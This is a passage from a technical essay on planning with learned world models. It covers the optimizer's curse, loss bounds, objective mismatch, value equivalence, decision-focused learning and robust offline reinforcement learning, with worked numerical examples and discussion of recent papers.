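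With σ = 0.01, assuming a motor strength of 0.999 is enough to make the plug-in controller unstable. A designer can guard against this by tuning both the controller and the filter as if σ were 0.1. This makes them less aggressive, so the motor can be about 0.4% stronger than assumed before the system becomes unstable. If the model is exactly right, this tuning raises the average cost per step from about 52 to about 64. If the model fixes the motor's strength at the wrong value, the tuning is worth the higher cost because it keeps the system stable, and this remains true however long the agent learns.

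## Planners that search a learned nonlinear model

In Lee and colleagues' fragile example, the agent's model had one wrong number, the strength of its motor. A neural network that predicts camera images can be accurate about one plan and badly wrong about a slightly different one. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* compares many plans before each movement and starts on the one the network rates best, which is often one it has overrated.

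### The best-looking plan and its error

Suppose that 100 plans all have a true cost of 12, and that a model predicts each cost with an independent normal error of mean zero and standard deviation one. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one the model underestimates most. That prediction is about 9.5 on average, even though each individual prediction is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions. In their illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking of three equally good options seems 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, on average. This gap grows to 2.5 with 100 options and 3.9 with 10,000.

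*Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners with visual world models, approximates the expected largest error among N plans as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This is somewhat too high for small N (3.0σ instead of 2.5σ for 100 plans). The formula also assumes that the choice of plans doesn't depend on their errors. The cross-entropy method violates this assumption, since each round draws new plans near those the model just rated highly. *Search or Scoring?* therefore treats the formula as a prediction to test rather than a guarantee.

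If all the plans are equally good, the agent gets a worse result than it predicted, but no other plan would have done better. The agent loses when it picks an overrated plan over a better one. This can happen if it also has a familiar plan with a cost of 10, which the model predicts exactly. Each unfamiliar plan still has a cost of 12 and a prediction error with a standard deviation of one, but the number of unfamiliar plans now varies.

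| Unfamiliar plans | Chance that the planner picks one | Average predicted cost of its choice | Average true cost of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 9.92 | 10.41 |
| 100 | 90% | 9.48 | 11.80 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 8.76 | 12.00 |

The errors on unfamiliar plans are no larger in the last row than in the first. The only difference is that the planner searches more widely, which lowers the predicted cost and raises the true cost.

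### When a wider search helps

The effect reverses if the plans' true costs vary much more than the errors do. Suppose the true costs have a standard deviation of 5, while the errors still have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 plans then costs 12.3 less than the average plan, and the best-looking of 1,000 costs 15.9 less. A perfect model would pick one of the 1,000 that costs 16.2 less. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures in their paper but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out.

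Trained networks can be in this favourable position. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that wider searches and more frequent replanning both raised success without any change to the score that ranked the plans. In the simulated task Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A single search over 9,000 action sequences succeeded in 67.4% of episodes, while repeated small searches over 1,920 sequences in total succeeded in 36.1%. In a maze task, the repeated small searches did better, succeeding in 89.6% of episodes against 77.1% for the single search.

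After a wide search, a plan picked at random from the final candidates succeeded about as often as the top-rated one. The score helped the search find good plans but was of little use for choosing among them.

### A limit on the loss

How much can a planner lose by trusting its predictions? You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, a preprint, prove a simple limit. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost. The planner chooses û, which has the lowest predicted cost, while u* has the lowest true cost. Let g be the largest difference between predicted and true cost, in either direction, over all the plans considered. Then

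D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The outer steps follow from the definition of g, and the middle step holds because the planner chose û for its low predicted cost. The loss, D(û) − D(u*), is therefore at most 2g, and it can reach this limit. If one plan costs 10, another costs 14 and the model predicts 12 for both, then g is 2, and a planner that breaks the tie by choosing the second plan has a loss of 4.

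Keeping track of the signs gives a sharper version:

loss ≤ [D̂(u*) − D(u*)] + [D(û) − D̂(û)]

The first bracket is the overestimate of the best plan's cost, and the second is the underestimate of the chosen plan's cost. Underestimates cause most of the harm. An overestimate matters only if it makes the planner miss the best plan, and even then the planner can use the next best. An underestimate of any of the thousands of plans in the search can matter, because the planner selects plans with low predicted cost.

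Overestimating a plan's cost can cause a loss, just as underestimating it can. You et al. say that only underestimates affect the loss, but their own inequality contradicts this. They also say that the prediction has to be right at the plan the planner commits to, but that isn't enough to prevent a loss. Suppose the best plan costs 10 but the model predicts 20, and another plan costs 14, as predicted. The planner takes the second plan and loses 4, even though its prediction for that plan was exact.

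### Why a low training error gives no guarantee

Suppose a motor moves an arm by exactly u when given a command u of up to 5. Above 5, an overload switch cuts the power and the arm stays where it is. The recordings contain only commands up to 5, so a model that has learned "the arm moves by u" makes no error on any of them. The target is 10 away, and the planner minimizes the remaining distance. It commands 10 because the model predicts that the arm will reach the target, but the arm doesn't move. A command of 5 would have halved the distance.

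The training error is an average over the situations in the recordings, but g depends on the situations the planner considers. If no situation is more than 50 times as common in the search as in the recordings, the mean squared error in the search is at most 50 times the mean squared training error. For situations that never occur in the recordings, the training error places no limit on the model's error.

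A low average error can hide large errors on a few plans, even within the recorded range. If the model's predicted cost is off by 100 for one plan in a million, this adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. A random choice would almost never pick such a plan, but a search for low predicted costs might.

This argument shows that a model with a small training error can fail badly, but it doesn't establish You and colleagues' conclusion that the correlation between training error and success tends to zero. In practice, a better network or more data may reduce errors both inside and outside the recorded range, so the correlation has to be measured.

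### Linear predictors and the single bowl

You et al. call a plan a "hole" if it scores best under the model but is actually bad. They claim that a linear predictor has no holes, arguing that linear predictions make the squared distance to the goal a quadratic bowl with only one minimum.

The motor with the overload switch is a counterexample. Its model is linear and fits the recordings perfectly, and the predicted squared distance, (10 − u)², has only one minimum. But that minimum is in the wrong place, at a command of 10, where the predicted squared distance is 0 and the true one is 100.

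Their own simulations point the same way. They gave a planner a linear model of an artificial system and measured its loss. When the system itself was linear, or when the actions could not carry it outside the region of the data, the loss was zero. When the system was nonlinear and the actions could carry it outside, the average loss was 0.61 with mild nonlinearity and 11.9 with strong nonlinearity. (Their theoretical limits for these cases were 20.5 and 564, so the theory says little about the actual size of the loss.)

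A linear predictor can't have many separate false minima among its plans. If the true system is also linear, data that determine the coefficients also determine the predictions, even far from the data.

### Gradual and sudden losses

Small errors do little harm in plug-in control of a linear system, because the true cost is nearly flat around the best rule. But a nonlinear model can be wrong about one plan and right about similar ones, so the loss can jump suddenly as the error grows. Suppose that passing an obstacle on the left has a cost of 10, passing it on the right has a cost of 14, and the model is right about the left. If the model underestimates the cost of going right by 3.9, the planner still goes left and loses nothing, but if it underestimates it by 4.1, the planner goes right and loses 4. The appendix by You and colleagues gives the general rule for a finite list of plans, which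 is that the planner always finds the best plan if 2g is smaller than the difference in cost between the best and second best. If 2g is larger than that difference, the planner may choose a different plan, and the flatness of the cost around the best one no longer limits the loss.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one decision rule scores strictly higher than another under the model but strictly lower in the true environment. The paper proves that such exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of rules is large.

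The definition is broad, however, because it counts reversals of any size. In the plug-in example, an agent that estimates 0.95 instead of 0.9 prefers a gain of 0.564 to one of 0.525, although 0.525 performs better on the true system. This reversal makes the model exploitable, but the agent loses only 0.004. So the theorem doesn't show that planning with an imperfect model must go badly. The paper also derives a horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation under a relaxed definition.

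### Training error and success in trained networks

You et al. trained small world models on Push-T and on a task of navigating between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method, drawing 300 plans per round and keeping the best 50. For each task, they trained three networks to predict one step ahead and three to predict several steps in a row.

On Push-T, the three one-step networks had nearly the same error on held-out recordings (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between this error and success was 0.024. Success had a rank correlation of 0.62 with accuracy on the states that the planner's candidates reached. In one training run, the version with the lowest error succeeded 90% of the time, while the version saved one epoch earlier succeeded 98%.

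With only twelve networks, a measured correlation of 0.024 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. Training on several steps raised average success on Push-T from 84.7% to 91.3%, but one weak network accounts for part of the difference, as You and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried choosing between networks by accuracy on the planner's states, which did no better than choosing by success.

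Another of their results limits the main claim, since it suggests that better predictions on recorded data can still help where there is room for improvement. They added a training term that made the network's predictions easier to translate into physical positions. Although this term is also an average over recorded data, the success rate rose by 7.8 percentage points on a task where the original network reached 65%, and by 1.2 to 5.0 points on three others.

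### Distant goals and unfamiliar movements

Errors can accumulate more in longer plans. If each step of a linear model adds an error of at most δ and multiplies earlier errors by a, the error after H steps is at most δ(1 + a + … + aᴴ⁻¹). With δ = 0.01 and a = 0.9, this bound is 0.09 after 20 steps and 0.10 after 80. With a = 1.05, it is 0.33 after 20 steps and 9.7 after 80.

In the unreviewed preprint *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how planners' success falls with distance to the goal in three world models on four tasks. Planners reached 87% of goals that were 20 steps away, but only 42% of those 80 steps away. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch between the planner's candidate action sequences and the training data. The planner draws its first candidates from a normal distribution. For a four-legged robot with eight joints, this produces a series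 of unrelated twitches, whereas the training data show coordinated steps.

They trained another network that turns random numbers into short movements like those in the recordings, and let the same planner search over these numbers. Success at 80 steps rose from 42% to 62%. When the four-legged robot had to reach a point two maze cells away, success rose from 0.4% to 38%.

The improvement may have two causes. The model predicts familiar movements more accurately, so the planner has fewer errors to find that make a bad plan look good. Searching over coordinated movements would also help a planner with a perfect model, since random actions rarely make a robot walk. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed the training term that made the planner's random numbers resemble those seen in training. This doesn't separate the two causes, because removing the term makes the candidate movements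 both less familiar to the model and less like walking.

### Realistic videos and poor decisions

Some planners use a video generator as their world model. For each candidate action, the generator produces a video of the result, and the planner chooses the action whose video ends best. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested such planners on kicking a simulated ball in a gusty wind, moving a simulated arm, and pushing blocks on a table in simulation and on real video. They scored decisions by *regret*, scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. Their main network had 28 million parameters, and they repeated each result with 20 random seeds. The paper names no journal or conference, so it should also count as an unreviewed preprint.

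In the simulated block-pushing task, decisions were no better when the videos were more accurate. Within any one trained network, the video's pixel accuracy was unrelated to regret (correlation about −0.03). When decisions from all the networks were pooled, the 22% with the most accurate videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Kim and colleagues' test, CURE, combines an estimate of the model's error with a measure of how well the training data cover the actions being compared. The 22% of decisions that passed it had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

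They also varied how often the recordings departed from one usual action. When 5% of the clips did, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the standard network's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77, so the wider search no longer helped but did little further damage. This is a milder result than the table of familiar and unfamiliar plans would suggest. Generating more videos per action and averaging them didn't help much either, because averaging removes random variation between videos but not the errors they share. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips from the original source cut it only to 0.38.

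The largest model they checked was CogVideoX-2B, a video generator that other researchers had trained on general video. With this model, decisions that passed the test had a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.245 for the rest. So even a large pretrained generator can lead a planner to much worse decisions in some cases than in others.

### Choosing among 256 plans

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), another preprint with no sign of peer review, separated a model's errors from the quality of the plans it evaluates. The network is a *world action model*, which both imitates recorded actions and predicts the results of actions. On Push-T, it first proposes 12 steps by imitation. The planner adds random variations to make 256 candidates, predicts the outcome of each, takes the first action of the candidate with the best predicted outcome, and starts again.

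Pandya trained the network 15 times on 164 human demonstrations alone, and 15 times on these demonstrations mixed with simulated continuations with randomly disturbed actions. Coverage in the table is the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode. Costs are roughly in pixels.

| Measure | Demonstrations only | With disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, recorded actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
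| Prediction error for the block, random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation of predicted and true costs | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| True cost of the chosen plan above the best of the 256 | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| True cost of the chosen plan above its predicted cost | 5.93 | 2.27 |
| Coverage with search | 43.8% | 78.4% |
| Coverage by imitation alone | 72.1% | 71.4% |

The two kinds of network were equally accurate on held-out demonstrations, so this usual check would not have distinguished them. On new episodes from a scripted expert, the second kind was also more accurate for recorded actions. Yet with only demonstrations to learn from, the agent did much worse when it searched than when it imitated, even though it looked at the scene after every action when searching and only after every fourth when imitating.

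The additional training reduced the network's overestimation of progress but did not eliminate it. When the better-trained network was used for search, the chosen plans had a predicted average progress of 10.9 pixels but an actual average of 1.2.

Pandya then replaced parts of the system with the exact simulator. When the simulator scored candidates proposed by the network, coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points, with gains in all 15 runs. When the simulator instead supplied the states from which the network proposed candidates, and the network still scored them, coverage did not detectably improve. In this system, errors in scoring plans therefore reduced coverage more than poor candidates did.

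The experiment was small and entirely simulated, and the network received the block's exact position as well as an image. A network trained only to imitate reached 78.3% coverage, about the same as the search with better scoring.

### What the planner needs besides a prediction

In Simon and Theil's problem, a point forecast was enough because the noise averaged zero and didn't depend on what the agent did. In the example of the 100 plans, each plan's error also averages zero, but the chosen plan's error does not, because the planner's choice determines which error the agent faces.

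Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing the options. Suppose that plans of a certain kind cost 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The model predicts 15 for plan A, with an error of standard deviation 2, and 12 for plan B, with an error of standard deviation 8. If everything is normally distributed, the corrected estimate keeps a share of the predicted difference from 20:

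share = 4² / (4² + error variance)

For A the share is 0.8, and the corrected cost is 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 16. For B the share is 0.2, and the corrected cost is 20 − 0.2 × 8 = 18.4. The planner should choose A, although B has the lower predicted cost. If both errors had a standard deviation of 2, B's corrected cost would be 13.6 and the planner should choose B.

A planner that minimises expected cost therefore still needs only one number per plan, provided that the number is corrected for the plan's likely error. A network's raw output does not include this correction. The correction applies to the cost, not the predicted image, so whoever makes it has to know the goal.

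It also requires a sound estimate of the error for each plan, which is hardest to get for the plans that need it most. With the overload switch, every error in the recordings was zero, so an engineer who judged the model's reliability from the recordings would not have corrected its prediction for a command of 10.

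## Whether a forecaster can be trained without knowing the planner's goal

Even a forecaster that isn't cautious may have to be trained with the planner's goal in mind. Simon and Theil's forecaster could be designed without it, but that forecaster had a correct model. A neural network has limited size and data, so it will make errors somewhere, and its training determines where. The usual training loss, the average squared error of the predictions, doesn't depend on the planner's goal.

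### Predicting the cup or the curtain

Suppose a robot faces a table with a cup on it and a curtain behind it. In the next second, the cup will slide 1 centimetre left or right, and the curtain will swing 10 centimetres left or right. The current image shows which way each will go. The robot's forecasting network has enough capacity to predict only one of the two movements, and it predicts that the other object will stay still.

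A network that predicts the curtain has a squared error of 1, all of it from the cup, while one that predicts the cup has a squared error of 100. Training on squared error therefore produces the curtain network. Consider a planner that must put the gripper where the cup will be, and whose loss is the square of the distance by which it misses. With the curtain network it aims for the middle and loses 1 every time, whereas it would lose nothing with the cup network, despite that network's much larger squared error. The curtain network would be better if the task were to catch the edge of the curtain. A larger network could predict both movements, which would remove the conflict.

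In 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch*. Engineers train the model to assign high probability to recorded outcomes, but judge the agent by how well it does its task. Lambert's group found that better one-step predictions did not always improve control.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a model must get right for planning. Their answer uses the *Bellman update*, the step by which a planner works backwards in time. For a decision rule π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update is

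(T v)(x) = E[cost of x and u + 0.95 v(next state)]

where u is the action that π chooses in state x. Repeating the update, from any starting function, converges to the total cost of following π. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of decision rules and a set of functions if they give the same update for every rule and every function in those sets.

In the gripper's task, the value of the next state depends only on the cup, so the cup network gives the same updates as the real environment and the curtain network does not. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model in this way even when the model class contains one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the more general criticism that classical methods train a model without regard to how the agent will use it, so the model may capture irrelevant aspects of the environment.

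Value equivalence is enough for good planning but not necessary for it, as the running example shows. The value function there is Px² plus a constant, so the update depends only on the mean and variance of the next state. A model with coin-toss noise is therefore value equivalent to one with normal noise of the same variance. A model with no noise is not value equivalent to them, because its updates are too low by 0.95P, or about 1.4, when c = 1. But the shortfall is the same for every action, so the noiseless model still leads to exactly the same actions, as Simon and Theil's certainty equivalence theorem implies.

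The more rules and functions a model must be right for, the fewer models qualify. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, where the agent already knows the costs, describing the transitions between states takes 180 free numbers. If the model must be right for two suitably different rules and five independent functions, at most 100 of these numbers remain free. With ten independent functions, none remain free, so only the true model qualifies.

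Grimm and colleagues tested the principle on three small simulated tasks: crossing four connected rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data with random actions and used each method to train models of various capacities. They then planned with the models and measured the results over 30 runs. Planning worked better with the value-equivalent models, especially when capacity was small. They used each model only on the task they had trained it for, so the experiments don't test whether a model can be reused for other tasks.

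### What MuZero keeps

DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, works roughly on this principle. Its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, then predicts the next list from that one and a proposed move. From each list, it also predicts the reward, the value of the position and the moves that a search would favour. Training compares only these last three predictions with what happened in the game and the search. The list doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the network can drop moving scenery that affects neither the score nor the choice of move.

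Grimm and colleagues describe MuZero and four earlier systems as forms of value equivalence. They call this description, which leaves out many details, a conjecture about the essential idea. They also suggest that MuZero may have performed better than the others because its training covers many sequences of moves and many functions.

### Estimating first or training through the decision

Operations researchers have studied a simpler version of the choice, in which the forecaster predicts costs and the planner picks the cheapest option. *Predict-then-optimise* fits the forecaster to the recorded costs and then gives its predictions to the planner. *Integrated learning* instead adjusts the forecaster to reduce the recorded cost of the planner's decisions. If y lists the true costs and z(ŷ) is the planner's choice given the predictions ŷ, the integrated loss is

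y · z(ŷ) − (lowest cost possible under y)

Suppose a robot carries trays of one, two or three cups, equally often. A short route carries a penalty of 4, 6 or 32, depending on the number of cups, and a long route always carries a penalty of 10. The forecaster predicts the long route's penalty correctly, but its predictions for the short route must be a linear function of the number of cups.

| | True cost of the short route | Least-squares line | Line trained through the decision |
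|---|---|---|---|
| One cup | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Two cups | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Three cups | 32 | 28 | 12 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 32 | 135 |
| Average cost if the long route costs 10 | 6.7 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Average cost if the long route costs 20 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The least-squares line sends trays of two cups the long way, because it has to bend towards the very high cost of three. The other line is badly wrong about three cups but falls on the correct side of 10 every time. (Many lines do, and this is one of them.)

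This result depends on the straight line. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 proof by Adam Elmachtoub and colleagues that predict-then-optimise has stochastically smaller regret when the model class is right and there is enough data. This means its regret is no more likely than that of integrated learning to exceed any given level. Integrated learning can do better when the class is wrong. Yichun Hu and colleagues found in 2022 that, for linear costs, estimating first can also reduce regret at a faster rate if the class is right and near-ties between decisions are rare enough.

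The forecaster learns less from each record with the integrated loss than with the squared error. If the prediction for two cups falls from 14 to 11, the robot still takes the long route and the integrated loss stays the same, but the squared error improves. When a line can fit the true costs, the extra information in the squared error helps the forecaster find it. When no line can, minimizing the squared error may use the line's limited flexibility to fit costs that don't affect the choice.

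### Training through a cautious decision

The integrated loss also makes the planner sensitive to small errors, since a prediction of 9.9 sends every tray one way and 10.1 sends them all the other. Tan and colleagues therefore add caution to the planner and train the forecaster through the cautious decision. Their planner minimises

ŷ · z + (γ/2) |z|²

where z lists how much it assigns to each option. This is the best reply to an opponent who changes the predicted costs by u and pays |u|²/(2γ), so γ works like the inverse of Hansen and Sargent's θ. With predicted costs of 9 and 10 and γ = 2, the planner sends 75% of the traffic by the cheaper route. If the first prediction rises to 9.9, the share falls smoothly to 52.5%.

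Tan and colleagues compared four methods on simulated transport networks. The forecasters used linear formulas to predict costs from 60 background variables. In the main setting, the network had 100 links, the true costs followed a fourth-degree polynomial, and there were 80 to 160 training examples. Over 20 repetitions, the new method had the lowest median decision loss with up to 140 examples and roughly matched the best method with 160. When the true costs were linear, it did about as well as the two methods that trained the forecaster through an ordinary decision, and its advantage over them grew as the polynomial's degree rose. Tan and colleagues plot the losses but don't tabulate them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gains.

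One of those two methods added caution only after training. It often did worse than the new method and never clearly beat it, so a forecaster trained through one planner may not suit a more cautious planner with the same goal.

In the transport experiments, the new method made better decisions than the two other decision-trained methods, even though its prediction errors were larger. Scale may explain part of the difference in prediction error. Tan and colleagues train with a simplified loss, and under the setting their theory favours, with symmetric noise, the ideal output is twice the average cost. Doubling every cost doesn't change which option is cheapest, but it greatly increases the squared error.

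In one of their portfolio experiments, least squares had the largest decision loss even though the true returns were linear. This is consistent with Elmachtoub's theorem, which concerns large samples, because the forecaster had to weigh 80 background variables. Having the right model class therefore isn't by itself a reason to estimate first.

Tan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much worse a learned forecaster does than the best forecaster for the same γ. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on γ, the bound shrinks like 1/(γ√N) with N examples. They conclude that a planner with little data should be more cautious. But as γ grows, the planner divides its traffic more evenly whatever the forecast, so there is less to learn, and the decision may be poor even when the learned forecaster is close to the best one for that γ.

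### Errors that affect the decision

If squared error is a poor guide to planning, an evaluator could count only the errors that matter to the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a simulated grid of 64 cells, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and six describe distractions. For each number, the researchers calculated how much, on average, a change in it would alter the best achievable value. *Decision-relevant prediction error* is the squared error over ten predicted steps, weighted by these amounts.

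One experiment tested 55 models, of which 48 were the true dynamics with different amounts of noise added and seven were trained neural networks. Across all 55, the planner's success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one whose noise affected only distractions, and 37% of the time with the other, whose noise fell mostly on the decision-relevant numbers.

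Much of this follows from the experiment's design. The planner looked up exact values using only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the other six could not affect it. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven trained networks. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, which would mean that larger errors went with more success, but seven networks are too few to establish that. Four of the networks, trained on the same 20,000 steps, show what went wrong.

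| Training loss | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Extra weight on picking up the key and opening the door | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Extra weight on the six relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Only the six relevant numbers | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The last network had the smallest errors of both kinds but almost always failed. Wang and colleagues explain that its longer predictions drifted away from the training data. The network takes all twelve numbers as input, so its guesses about the distractions, which it was not trained to make, feed into its next prediction. Averages over recorded behaviour can also miss errors on the plans that a search considers, and those errors bound a searching planner's loss.

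An evaluator also has to know which numbers matter. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, their estimate put about 40% of the weight on distractions, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Including a single distraction by mistake weakened the correlation among the noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

### Reasons to leave the goal out

A forecaster trained without a goal can serve several goals. In the tray example, if roadworks raise the cost of the long route to 20, the least-squares line leads to the right decision every time. A planner using the line trained for a cost of 10 sends three cups by the short route, at a cost of 32. A designer could train a new line that works for both long-route costs, such as one that predicts −7, 8 and 23. But if the long route might also cost 3, no straight line leads to the right decision at all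 three costs.

Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on the task. One of their distractions was a colour that stayed fixed during each episode. Noise in the predicted colour did no harm until they introduced a second task, in which the colour showed which of two goals was safe. Success then fell from 97% to 82%. They also cite a 2024 study by Jinke He and colleagues, which found that MuZero's model was accurate on the kinds of play it had trained on but poor at predicting the results of unfamiliar decision rules, which a new goal usually requires.

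A goal-free forecaster is also easier to check against data. If it predicts 12 and the outcome is 32, something is wrong. The same error is harmless in the line trained through the decision as long as the long route costs 10, so an inspector has to work out the planner's choice before deciding whether there is a fault.

Training through the decision also lets the goal influence the forecasts. Suppose the recorded costs leave out damage to the robot, so a designer makes the planner add 5 to every prediction for the short route. With two cups, an accurate forecast of 6 becomes 11, and the robot takes the long route, as the designer intended. But the short route has the lower recorded cost, so integrated training pushes the forecast below 5, because the robot then takes the short route and the training loss falls. Training on squared error would not reward a forecast below 6.

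Squared error isn't neutral either, because it depends on the units. If the designer measured the cup in tenths of a millimetre and the curtain in centimetres, the same training would produce the cup network. Every loss gives some errors more weight than others, and if the goal doesn't set those weights, something else does, such as the choice of units.

### Letting the goal choose the data

The goal can influence training through the recordings rather than the loss. Chu and colleagues point out that an agent's own experience improves its model in the situations that matter to its decisions. In Wang and colleagues' grid, a network trained on 12,000 steps of random movement rarely saw the agent pick up the key. It never learned what happens then, and the planner never succeeded. The network that treated all numbers equally reached 75% success with 20,000 steps, 40% of them from an expert that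 knew the task, though this network was also larger. Its loss still rewarded only accurate prediction, so an inspector could check the network in the ordinary way.

Broader data can help even without reference to the goal. Training on Pandya's randomly disturbed actions greatly improved planning on Push-T, although the disturbances weren't chosen to suit the task. These results favour improving the data before changing the loss, at least when the network is large enough to learn what the data contain. The results from Grimm's and Tan's groups favour a goal-aware loss when the model is too small or too simple. None of these experiments trained forecasters of the same size with and without a goal-aware loss and then changed the goal, which would test the trade-off directly.

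### Knowing the range of possible goals

Knowing what kind of goal the planner has may be enough to train a forecaster, even if the exact goal is unknown. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is value equivalent for a few functions is also value equivalent for every weighted sum of them. Every quadratic is a weighted sum of 1, x and x², so in the running example, a model with the right mean and variance for the next state after each action works for every quadratic goal. For the pole-balancing task, they trained the model's dynamics on randomly generated neural networks in place of value functions for the task. This required knowing how the planner represents values, but not its goal.

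Training a model for a very broad range of goals brings back the original problem. Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues trained models against the least favourable value function in a set. Kavosh Asadi and colleagues showed in 2018 that this is equivalent to minimising Wasserstein distance if the set contains every function whose slope stays within a limit. By that measure, the curtain network is off by 1 and the cup network by 10, so training would again choose the curtain network.

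Knowing the range of possible goals is not enough to make a cautious forecast. The same ordinary forecaster works for every quadratic goal, but a cautious forecast may have to err in opposite directions for two different quadratic goals. This is why adversarially trained models need the planner's objective during training.

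## Where to put the distrust in a learned agent

Adversarial training puts the agent's caution into the forecast, so it needs the planner's objective. A designer can also put the caution into the reward, the planner, or a separate check before the agent acts. The choice matters most in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns its decision rule only from fixed recordings, so no new experience corrects the model before the agent relies on it.

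The motor with the overload switch cuts out at commands above 5, and the recordings contain no such commands. When the target is 10 away, the best command is 5, but a planner relying on the recordings commands 10 and the arm doesn't move.

### In the forecast

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of each next state. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces each list of probabilities with a set of lists. Garud Iyengar showed in 2005 how to solve such problems by working backwards in time with the update

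V(x) = max over u, min over p, of [reward(x, u) + γ Σ p(x′) V(x′)]

For each action, the planner finds the worst list of probabilities in the set, then takes the action whose worst case is best. Suppose a robot must carry a cup for two steps, and delivering it is worth 10. At each step the cup slips with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and the best estimate is 0.1. The robot can instead set the cup down at once, which is worth 7. Working backwards, the robust planner values the cup at 10 on delivery, 8 one step earlier and 6.4 at the start, so it sets the cup down. An ordinary planner that uses the estimate of 0.1 values carrying the cup at 8.1, so it carries it.

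The designer usually has to specify these sets in advance, as Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, point out. Their method, RAMBO, lets the recordings define the set. It contains every model that stays close to the best-fitting model on average over the recorded situations, and nothing restricts those models elsewhere. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train several neural networks separately on the recordings, so that each gives a high probability to what happened. Such a group is an *ensemble*.
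2. Start from recorded states, run the model forward a few steps under the current decision rule, and store the simulated experience.
3. Improve the decision rule and its value function on a mixture of recorded and simulated experience.
4. Adjust the model to make the decision rule look worse, and return to step 2.

The adjustment in step 4 minimises

λ × (value of the rule under the model) − (average log-probability of the recorded outcomes)

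In practice, the algorithm simulates a transition and compares the result with the average for that state and action. It then makes better-than-average results less probable and worse ones more probable. Rigter and colleagues set λ to 0.0003 or zero, so the recordings outweigh this adjustment wherever they exist. For the overloaded motor, no recording contradicts a forecast that a command of 10 will leave the arm where it is. If the network can change its forecast for 10 in this way without making its predictions for commands below 5 less accurate, the planner chooses 5.

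For an idealised version of this problem, the worst-case value is very probably no higher than the true value. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true dynamics, so it doesn't cover misspecification. The algorithm also solves the idealised problem only approximately.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on 12 standard data sets recorded from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. RAMBO's scores totalled 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial step. But for each data set, they reported the best of three settings after trying all three in the simulator, and on some data sets the best setting was the one with no adversarial step. When they chose the setting from the recorded data alone, the total was 786. On a set of maze tasks, RAMBO scored 67, while the best method that used no model scored 378.

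Later researchers found RAMBO hard to train. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that RAMBO's learning was unstable and that the paper's own adversarial method scored higher across 12 tasks. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) also finds RAMBO too conservative. Its method, ROMI, limits the pressure on the model by training it to predict a next state whose value is close to the lowest in a bounded set of states. The designer still has to choose the degree of caution before training and cannot change it afterwards.

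*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the order, choosing the decision rule first and then the model that harms it most. The order made no difference in Hansen and Sargent's problem, which had a saddle point, but neural networks don't guarantee one. Without a saddle point, the best rule for a single bad model can be reckless, as the example of the two grips showed, so it is safer to choose the rule by its value under the model that is worst for it. The method outperformed other offline methods on 12 noisy robot tasks and three tasks of controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

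### In the reward

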